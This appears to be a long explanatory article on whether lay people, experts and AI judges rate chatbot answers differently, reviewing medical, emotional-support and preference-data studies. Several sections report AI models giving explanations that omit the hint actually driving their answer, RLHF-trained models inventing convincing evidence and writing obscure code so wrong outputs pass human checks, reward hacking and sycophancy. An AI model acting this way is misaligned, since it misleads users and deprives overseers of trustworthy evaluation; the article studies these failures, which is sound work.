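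Specialists may benefit more from an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when the predictions came with explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

### When the AI answers first

Participants in both experiments answered twice. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their first answer, then answered again with it hidden. Among lay participants, the share who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average in this group than in the other half. Among physicians who read written explanations, it was 19 points higher. Xu told Columbia DBMI that these explanations "produced particularly strong deference" when they came first.

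These differences are suggestive at best. The increase for lay participants was not statistically significant, and the supplementary analysis found no significant effect of the order on deference among physicians either. The order also made little difference to accuracy in the second round, where the two lay groups were half a point apart and the two physician groups two points apart. The study's abstract nevertheless says that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong.

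If the effect is real, it matters for training chatbots, because people who supply preference data normally see the answers before forming their own view. A contractor comparing two answers about an itchy red ring on the skin reads "eczema" and "ringworm" without first being asked to write down a diagnosis, which most contractors couldn't do anyway.

### Following an answer and preferring it

The dermatology study is stronger evidence than the comparisons of stories and poems in one important respect, because calling a melanoma a harmless mole is a factual error rather than a matter of taste. The researchers also assigned the explanations at random and compared people's answers with and without the AI's help, so personality and prior skill can't easily explain the lay results.

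However, the study measured reliance, meaning how far the AI's answer changed a person's own decision, whereas a reward model learns from preferences. The two can differ, since a patient may follow a blunt answer they dislike, or enjoy a friendly answer but still check it with a doctor.

Strong reliance on explanations need not produce bad preference data. If a lay judge compares two answers about the rash and both are explained equally well, the explanations make both more convincing, and their effect on the comparison cancels out. The judge may still be unable to tell which diagnosis is right, but a guess only adds noise. The serious damage comes when the wrong answer has the better explanation. Xu and colleagues measured how much influence a fluent explanation has, but their design does not show how often the more fluent of two answers is the wrong one.

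Shekar and colleagues came closer to measuring preference in a 2025 NEJM AI study, which MIT Media Lab summarizes in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They had 300 people without medical expertise evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the others. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy.

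The participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. Many said they would follow the inaccurate advice, some of which was potentially harmful, or would seek medical care they didn't need. The ratings did carry some information about accuracy, since the accurate AI answers seem to have scored higher than the inaccurate ones. But training a reward model on these ratings would do little to make it score a doctor's answer above an inaccurate AI answer.

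The experts also rated the AI's answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on experts. One possible reason is that good prose impresses doctors too, in which case they shared a blind spot with the lay participants. Another is that the AI's answers really were better on the whole and the doctors marked them down out of prejudice when they saw the label, which would make the blind ratings fairer. To decide between these explanations, one would need to know whether hiding the source raised the experts' ratings of inaccurate answers as much as those of accurate ones.

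Physicians assigned the accuracy labels by reading the answers, and no biopsy or later diagnosis confirmed them. The labels are still much better than nothing, because a physician who sets out to check facts will probably notice more than one who gives an overall impression. But if these physicians missed an error, the study would count a bad answer as a good one.

### Reasons that played no part in the answer

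*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared how both groups rated answers from newer models. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answered 30 questions that people had posted on an online medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. Only the physicians' ratings separated the models.

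We would expect this if lay people couldn't see differences that mattered, but the study can't establish that. Fifteen raters are very few, and the two groups answered different questions. Physicians rated qualities such as medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while lay participants rated how easy an answer was to understand and act on, and how far they trusted it. Three models can be equally readable and still differ in accuracy, so both groups may have been right. The researchers also capped Claude's answers at 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and a patient might appreciate a short answer that a physician would mark down as incomplete.

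The same study has firmer evidence about the explanations themselves. In one test, the researchers gave the models 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of a medical licensing exam, each with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases.

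Such an explanation gives medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint. The written explanations in the dermatology study were similar, because GPT-4V was justifying a conclusion that another model had reached. An expert cannot discover the hint any more easily than a patient can, because the explanation leaves it out, but the expert is better able to notice when the answer is wrong.

In another test, the researchers removed information from a question one step at a time, following the steps in the model's explanation. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the stated reasoning often had little to do with the choice. This result is weaker evidence than the hints, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor might also reach the right answer without one of them.

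### Why an irrelevant detail can persuade

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) showed in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* that people can find an explanation more satisfying because of a detail that explains nothing. They gave people short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by either a good explanation or a circular one. One phenomenon was that people overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The circular one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding.

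Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe. These remarks added nothing to the logic, but novices rated the explanations as follows, on a scale from −3 to +3:

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Circular | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The neuroscience barely changed the novices' ratings of the good explanations but raised their ratings of the circular ones by 0.89 points, so the gap between the two fell from 1.59 points to 0.74. In the rating model set out earlier, surface appeal adds the same bonus to any answer. The novices' ratings suggest a worse problem, because the bonus went mainly to the bad explanations and hid their flaws.

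Students in a cognitive neuroscience course were also swayed by the irrelevant neuroscience, and a semester of study made no clear difference. Experts were not swayed, and they even rated good explanations lower when these contained it, perhaps because they recognized it as padding. The groups were small, with 81 novices, 22 students and 48 experts, but the difference between students and experts matches the dermatology study, where the medical students were more deferential than the practising physicians. A little training may teach people a field's vocabulary before it teaches them to notice when that vocabulary adds nothing to an explanation.

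One objection was that the neuroscience made the explanations longer, and people may like longer ones. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, found that irrelevant neuroscience still raised ratings more than irrelevant social science did. Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) combined 60 experiments in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy* and found a small but reliable effect that varied considerably between studies. The effect was stronger for text than for brain images, and stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they gave a verdict as mock jurors. If the same holds for medical answers, surface appeal could distort preference data more than it distorts what people do, though nobody has tested this directly.

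The comparison with medical explanations is inexact because a remark about the frontal lobe was irrelevant by design, while GPT-4V wrote about borders, colors and symmetry, which do help to identify a melanoma. Xu and colleagues suggest that its explanations might also mislead by changing what people see. Someone who has just read that a mole has an irregular border may look again and see one, and removing the jargon alone would not prevent that. The experiment didn't separate this effect from the explanation's effect on how satisfied people feel.

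### What patients want from an answer

Patients also have good reasons to rate answers differently from doctors. A person with a rash needs to understand the answer, remember it and act on it. A dermatologist already understands it, so they are a poor judge of whether anyone else would. The dispute among psychiatrists about cold but safe answers shows that clinicians disagree about how much a kind manner matters. The same question arises in ratings of emotional support.

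An accurate diagnosis can still leave a patient unsure what to do next. Lutton (2026) reports on a randomized trial in JAMA Dermatology in which lay people tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. Those with an AI tool were right 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who searched the web. A third group used an interface that looked the same but had a panel of dermatologists behind it, and they were right 36.2% of the time. The AI tool also made people more confident, but it didn't improve their understanding of what to do next. Physicians who rated its suggestions only for accuracy would have missed that problem.

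Trust can also depend on things outside the text of an answer. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed that a doctor had given them, and MIT Media Lab reports that they still valued a doctor's involvement. It is reasonable to care who is answering, because a doctor can ask a follow-up question and is accountable for bad advice, though participants may simply have been deferring to a title.

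Still, patients value kindness in an answer on the assumption that it is right, and few would knowingly accept a wrong diagnosis for a pleasant tone. If they prefer answer A, the warm one about eczema, that is a reason to make answer B kinder while keeping its ringworm diagnosis and its warning about steroid cream. A developer who records only that lay judges chose A can't tell that they wanted a kinder version of B.

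Researchers could test whether judges are disagreeing about tone or diagnosis by varying one at a time. If two answers give the same diagnosis in different tones, a lay preference for the gentler one is useful information about patients, and a dermatologist who disagrees has no special authority. Lay judges who choose at random, or choose the wrong answer, when only the diagnosis differs are not qualified to supervise the chatbot on that question.

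Clarity needs a different check, because the neuroscience experiments suggest that people can feel they understand something when they don't. Researchers could ask readers what they would buy at the pharmacy and when they would see a doctor, rather than how clear an answer was. Someone who would still buy the steroid cream after reading answer B has not understood the answer, even if a dermatologist thinks it is clear.

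## Rating studies of chatbot answers

Afolabi and colleagues asked physicians and lay people different questions about the same medical answers, so they couldn't tell whether the lay people had missed anything. Other researchers have asked both groups to look for the same things in the same chatbot answers. The most detailed of these studies deals with emotional support, where a reply can be kind and free of factual errors without helping the reader.

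### Comforting people and agreeing with them

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend of the writer and once as the writer's therapist. The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to write a rubric of nine things a reply might do. For each one, a judge marks whether the reply does it and, if so, rates how strongly from 1 to 4.

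A statistical analysis of 8,930 replies sorted the nine items into three behaviours, which Chi and colleagues call Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. If someone writes that a friend has cancelled dinner again and obviously doesn't care about them, a soothing reply says that it makes sense to feel hurt. A reframing reply suggests that the friend may be overwhelmed. An endorsing reply states as fact that the friend doesn't care, which the chatbot can't know, or agrees that the friend is to blame. A reply can do all three, and how much a reply soothed was almost unrelated to how much it endorsed (a correlation of 0.04).

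Both personas made the replies more soothing. The therapist persona also led to more reframing and less endorsing, while the friend persona had the opposite effect. The friend's replies were 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist's to state as fact a guess about someone's motives or how things would turn out.

Endorsement is sometimes right, since a person who has been treated badly may need to hear that they were. The study didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show that endorsing replies do harm. But a judge needs only the reply itself to check whether it states a guess as fact, which makes this a narrower question than whether the reply is good.

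### What the lay judges noticed

Two experts from a university's professional counselling program rated 60 of the replies with the rubric. The researchers recruited 94 American adults as lay judges through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for research. The lay judges rated 90 replies, including the experts' 60, with a version of the rubric adapted for them. Neither group knew which persona had produced a reply. About three lay judges rated each reply, and the table compares their majority verdict with the experts' verdict where both experts agreed.

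| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay majority noticed it when both experts said it was present | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Lay majority agreed when both experts said it was absent | 59% | 80% | 86% |

For Endorse, the lay judges caught 18 of 30 cases. Chi and colleagues conclude that lay people find this behaviour particularly hard to identify, but their figures also fit the explanation that the lay judges were more willing to call a reply soothing than to say it endorsed something. The two rows add up to 145 for Soothe, 147 for Reframe and 146 for Endorse, so the lay judges were about equally good at telling replies with each behaviour from replies without it. Either way, a developer who used lay judges to count endorsing replies would get too low a number.

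The 30 cases are also weaker evidence than they look. Each reply has three Endorse items, so the cases could come from as few as ten replies, and the published margin of error (42% to 75%) is probably too narrow. A case counted only if both experts had marked it, so neither expert could miss any. The two experts agreed only moderately about Endorse, so a third might have missed some of these cases too.

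The lay judges also rated how helpful each reply was, from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.87 for the friend persona, 2.78 for the therapist persona and 2.73 for replies with no persona. The judges could often tell which replies used the therapist persona, but they didn't find those replies more or less helpful than the others. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that preference ratings don't capture endorsement.

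That may be true, but the near-equal averages are weak evidence for it. In the full set of replies, the friend and therapist personas differed on Endorse by only about 0.3 standard deviations. Even if each standard deviation of endorsement raised a reply's helpfulness rating by half a point, the personas' average helpfulness ratings would differ by only about 0.15 points, which is within the study's margin of error (−0.08 to 0.27). A more informative test would compare the helpfulness ratings of strongly and weakly endorsing replies, regardless of persona.

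### How much disagreement is noise

The study also measured agreement between the average lay and average expert ratings of strength. It was 0.41 for Endorse, the lowest of the three. But lay judges hardly agreed with one another about Endorse either, so noise alone would keep this figure low. Spearman's correction estimates how much the noise lowers it.

Averaging makes ratings more reliable. If one judge has a reliability of $R$, the standard formula gives the average of $k$ similar judges a reliability of

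$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

For Endorse, one lay judge has a reliability of 0.08, so the average of three has a reliability of $0.24/1.16$, or about 0.21. One expert has a reliability of 0.40, so the average of two has $0.80/1.40$, or about 0.57. If the two groups held identical underlying views, their averages should correlate at about $\sqrt{0.21 \times 0.57}$, or 0.34. The table shows the same calculation for all three behaviours.

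| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of three lay judges | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Reliability of two experts | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Expected agreement with identical views | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Observed agreement | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Observed divided by expected | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.19 |

Agreement between lay people and experts on Endorse was no lower than noise alone would produce, so the ratings provide no evidence that the two groups rank replies differently there. The evidence for a gap on Endorse comes from the missed cases. If anything, the rankings suggest a gap on Soothe and Reframe, where agreement was about a fifth lower than expected.

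These figures are rough. A correlation can't exceed 1, so at least one of the inputs behind the 1.19 is inaccurate. The formula is meant for correlations, but the study reports weighted kappa and an intraclass correlation, which also fall when one judge is stricter than another. The lay reliabilities come from all 90 replies, while the comparison with experts covers only 60.

The biggest uncertainty is the lay reliability of 0.08, which has a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.19. If the reliability were zero, the lay ratings would be pure noise and should not have agreed with the experts at all. A reliability of about 0.12 would be enough to make the observed agreement possible. At 0.19, the corrected agreement would be 0.84, which would allow for a modest gap between lay and expert judgments.

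Noise is still a practical problem in collecting such ratings. If the reliability of a single lay judge on Endorse is about 0.08, it would take eight to match the reliability of one expert and about 35 to reach 0.75.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Earlier experiments found a similar pattern with factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several chatbots to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample themselves, and their judgments served as the expert standard. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

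| Instruction to the chatbot | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the authors found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Complex language didn't have this effect, since the crowdworkers reported errors in 5.1% of simply worded answers and 4.4% of complex ones. The confident tone seems to have discouraged the crowdworkers from checking.

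The authors knew what they were testing, so they were not neutral experts. They also checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only a handful of answers. Cautious answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowd's figures are low partly because Hosking and colleagues usually used the most common verdict, so an error that only one person noticed didn't count. But none of this explains why the crowd reported fewer errors in the answers where the authors found more.

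Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of answers, which is closer to how developers collect preference data. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed, although better answers may sound more assertive. In a separate set of answers, a refusal to help lowered the overall score much more than a factual error did. Crowdworkers also marked answers as less factual when the answers had been written for a different question, even though the facts were the same, apparently because people's general impression of an answer affects how they judge its details.

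*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared crowdworkers, experts and AI judges on answers with different kinds of flaws. The crowdworkers gave similar scores to the sets of answers that contained factual errors, which suggests they did little checking. The experts and AI judges did check facts, but not reliably. GPT-4 gave answers with several minor factual errors an Elo rating of 1206, and correct but short answers 1096. By the Elo formula, GPT-4 would prefer the flawed answer about 65% of the time.

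These error rates are out of date because chatbots have improved a great deal since 2023, though the people judging their answers have probably changed less.

### Ten thousand ordinary comparisons

Those researchers chose answers to reveal particular weaknesses. MultiPref, the set of about 10,000 comparisons that produced Jha's figures cited earlier, is more typical of the data that developers train on.

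When MultiPref's two experts agreed with each other and its two crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, a rate that chance alone could produce. Jha also analysed MT-Bench, a second dataset, in which the benchmark's own authors and a group of recruited experts judged the same answers. Those groups chose opposite winners in 8.5% of comparable cases. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that choosing opposite winners about 9% of the time is not specific to comparisons with crowdworkers.

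The reasons for disagreement matter more than the rate. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) classified 50 MultiPref comparisons by why the four judges had disagreed, often giving more than one reason for each. Answer length played a part in 38% of them, formatting in 20%, an unclear question in 20% and errors in only 14% (seven comparisons). The researchers did not separate disagreements between experts and crowdworkers from disagreements within each group, and they may have missed errors that only a specialist would recognise.

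Many of the questions had no expert answer. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two chatbots answered in 356 and 53 words. A chemist and a crowdworker may prefer different answers, but the chemist's training doesn't help in judging which is better. MultiPref is therefore good evidence that experts and crowdworkers judge everyday chatbot answers in broadly similar ways. It is much weaker evidence about questions like the one about the rash, which are a small share of the total.

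Training can also hide disagreement between judges. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and found that the models favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. This happened even when the training data included every judge's vote and not just the majority's. A developer who looked only at the reward model's scores would not know that the judges had disagreed.

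### Whether AI judges side with experts or lay people

AI judges now do much of this rating, so it matters whose judgment they match. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people for each field compared the same pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with each group about which answer was better overall.

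| | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Diet | 64% | 80% |
| Mental health | 60% | 80% |

The experts agreed with one another 75% of the time on diet and 72% on mental health, more often than GPT-4 agreed with them. The experts' comments suggest why. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems. It also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts worried that too much detail would overwhelm a patient.

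Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field and lowered its agreement with lay people by the same amount. That change may represent only one question per field. All of these percentages are multiples of four, as they would be if Szymanski and colleagues compared GPT-4 with each group's majority choice on 25 questions per field. On that assumption, GPT-4 matched lay people on 40 of the 50 questions across both fields and experts on 31, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

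Jha found a smaller lean in the same direction with newer models and far more data. Three open-weight AI judges agreed with the majority of crowdworkers in MultiPref 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the majority of experts. Answer order and reply format had larger effects. The judges reversed their preference in 24% to 45% of comparisons when Jha swapped the order of the two answers. When Jha changed only the required reply format for one judge, that judge gave the same verdict 47% of the time.

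In the emotional-support study, by contrast, the AI judges' ratings seem closer to the experts' than to the lay raters'. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 applied the full rubric to the same replies as the experts. Their agreement with the expert average ranged from 0.63 to 0.72 across the three behaviours, compared with 0.30 to 0.42 for the lay average.

Part of that difference comes from noise in the lay ratings. We can apply the same correction to the two AI judges if we treat their agreement with each other as a measure of their reliability. On Soothe and Reframe, they still resemble the experts more, with corrected values of about 0.8 to 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for lay people. On Endorse, they match both groups about as well as the noise allows. The evidence that the AI judges resemble the experts more is therefore weakest for Endorse, the behaviour that lay people supposedly can't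 see.

The remaining difference between the studies probably comes from what the researchers asked. Szymanski and colleagues and Jha asked for an overall preference, which leaves a model to judge by whatever preferences it learned in training. Both papers suggest that these preferences reflect lay taste, because developers often train models on crowdworkers' choices, though neither tested the idea. Chi and colleagues instead defined each behaviour, gave an example of each level of strength and told the AI judges that they had PhD-level expertise in clinical psychology. The experts used the same rubric, so some of their agreement with the AI judges came from following the same instructions. Lay judges used a different version, which may have lowered their agreement with both the experts and the AI judges.

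Newer models may also be better judges, but that can't be the whole explanation because Jha's judges were also recent, though smaller. Detailed instructions don't always work either. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the full guidelines that human experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. On average, the models matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time. GPT-4o scored 84.5% on one legal task and 44.5% on another. These models are now old, but the range shows that a developer has to test an AI judge on each task separately.

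A direct experiment would give one AI judge the same replies twice, asking first for an overall preference and then for a verdict on each item of an expert rubric. If its first answers resembled lay judgments and its second resembled the experts', the difference would be due to the question rather than the model.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether an AI judge can replace a member of a human panel. They remove each person in turn and check whether the AI judge or that person agrees better with the rest of the panel, allowing for the AI's lower cost. The AI judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the panel members. The test needs at least three people, so the two experts in the emotional-support study would not have been enough. The choice of panel also matters, because an AI judge that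 shares lay people's mistakes could easily pass against a lay panel.

### Prolific's defence of the crowd

The largest recent study gives a more favourable picture of lay judges. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports on 23,707 people in Britain and the United States who each talked to two unnamed chatbots about whatever they liked and then chose the better one. By June 2026 they had cast 50,769 votes for one chatbot over the other, covering 51 models. Prolific concludes that participants prefer substance to surface by about 2.5 to 1.

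That ratio compares votes in which the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering with votes in which a longer or more flattering answer won although it was less effective. Prolific says that the share of votes decided on surface qualities rose from 6.6% to nearly 9% between mid-2025 and 2026, while the lead of substance wins over surface wins shrank from about 10 percentage points to 6. If these figures refer to the same two categories, they cover only about a quarter of the votes, and the ratio had fallen to about 1.7 to 1 by 2026.

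Prolific also estimated how much each quality helps an answer, allowing for some models being better than others. When two answers are otherwise equal, one that is a standard deviation more effective wins about 56% of the time, and one that is a standard deviation more flattering wins about 53% of the time. Longer answers do slightly worse, so the raters were not simply choosing the longer answer. They did slightly favor flattery, however, and a reward model could learn that preference.

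Prolific sells access to crowd judges, so it has an interest in showing that they have good taste, though it also published the finding about flattery, which doesn't help its case. It reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got top marks for helpfulness and completeness but finished in the bottom half of the crowd's rankings. Prolific describes these models as careful and clinical, and says people preferred answers that felt more alive.

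A bigger problem is that AI judges scored how effective and how flattering each answer was. If AI judges share some of the crowd's preferences, as Szymanski and colleagues and Jha found, they may rate an answer as effective when a specialist would find it only superficially appealing. A confident answer about eczema could score highly for meeting the user's goal, and a vote for it would then count in the crowd's favour. Prolific could check this by having dermatologists, lawyers and other specialists rate a few hundred of the same conversations.

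## What happens when models are optimized for lay approval

The rating studies compared judges on existing answers, but training changes the answers. If a chatbot learns to produce whatever lay judges approve of, a small gap may widen, as it does in the best-of-16 example. Detecting this requires human ratings of the model's answers from before and after training, and an answer key to check the ratings against.

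### Wrong answers that pass more often

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind on two tasks. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, typically about 4,000 words long, and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

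Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they designed a reward that simulated a hurried programmer's checks. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the programming model earned its reward if its program passed the two easiest tests.

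Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. In the reading task, 35 people (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
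|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. In the first column, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so the increase doesn't seem to come from a lack of effort.

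The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

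As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the harm came from the flawed reward rather than from training itself.

The study didn't compare lay judges with experts. Its evaluators could read well or program, and were limited mainly by time. But a person with three minutes for a passage that takes fifteen to read is in much the same position as a lay judge with a medical answer, because both have to rely partly on how an answer sounds.

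### A reward that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a serious problem with the reading task. Both reward models received the question and the model's argument but not the passage, so they could assess whether an argument sounded good but not whether it was true.

The code cut each passage the model saw in training to about 480 tokens, and Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and could only learn to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

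They then repeated the Arena version with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2) and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, the opposite of the original result.

In their summary, they attribute the whole effect to the missing text, but their follow-up suggests that this explains only part of the effect. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompt must account for part of the difference. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows how often people would accept the repaired model's wrong answers.

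The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other sources of information, while the reward models had only the argument. Real judges often lack information, but few have as little as these reward models did. The reading result is best taken as showing what happens when a reward model can't detect the truth at all. It is little evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

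The programming result is more reliable because its reward came from running the programs. However, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged cramped code. The result also depends on only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

### When more training makes things worse

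A reward that does track quality can still fail if training goes on too long. Besides the best-of-n curve described earlier, Gao and colleagues fitted one for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain in the score given by the large reward model used as the standard. The distance from the original model, $d$, is the square root of the KL divergence, a common measure of how differently two models behave. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the peak distance. With best-of-n selection, it falls to zero at twice the peak distance.

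For best-of-n, the distance depends only on the number of answers:

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a distance of about 1.35 from the original model, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives only 3.16. Gao and colleagues settled on their formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to better results and less decline. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping early and didn't raise the best score.

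*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts as the standard, found that the same formula fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences without a separate reward model. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes work showing that, with an imperfect reward, quality can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

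Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar decline with newer models. They trained a model to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers, using an inexpensive AI judge, GPT-4o mini, to decide which criteria each answer met. Every 20 steps they tested the model on unfamiliar medical questions, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored its answers against criteria written by physicians. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score GPT-4o mini gave climbed to 72%.

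Both judges applied the same physicians' criteria, so expert criteria offer little protection if the judge applying them is too lenient. The three-point fall is small, but a parallel experiment on science questions produced a fall of more than 21 points. A constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell as the other rose. However, Sonnet's grading errors might have changed along with the answers, and no physician rated the answers. Training on a different random half of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always worked, raised the scores Sonnet gave late in training by 2 points on medicine and 7 on science.

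*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured the decline against an answer key. After training, a legal model got 141 of 320 test questions wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. Its "Confidence Theater Score", a measure of how lawyerly the answers looked, rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so the model may have lost some of that accuracy by avoiding an answer. The reported figures don't show whether a client would have found the new answers more convincing.

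Developers can collect fresh human feedback on the changed model and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows the decline but helps less each time.

### What users reward

The harm from training on approval depends partly on what people approve of. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how much the answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time, with the rest tied. The difference was slightly larger in an older dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and only 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

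Some of this preference is harmless, because users are often right and a good answer then agrees with them. But when Arena users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference rose to 23 points, while in Community Alignment it was slightly negative. Someone who has just described their own quarrel may not reliably judge an answer that takes their side. However, the two answers in Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may win for other reasons.

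Training can amplify even a modest preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who is wrong, increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-scoring ones. Suppose a chatbot accepts a user's false belief in 20% of its draft answers but 40% of the highest-scoring ones. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the chatbot will accept the false belief more often.

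Training a model to sound warm can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that this training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

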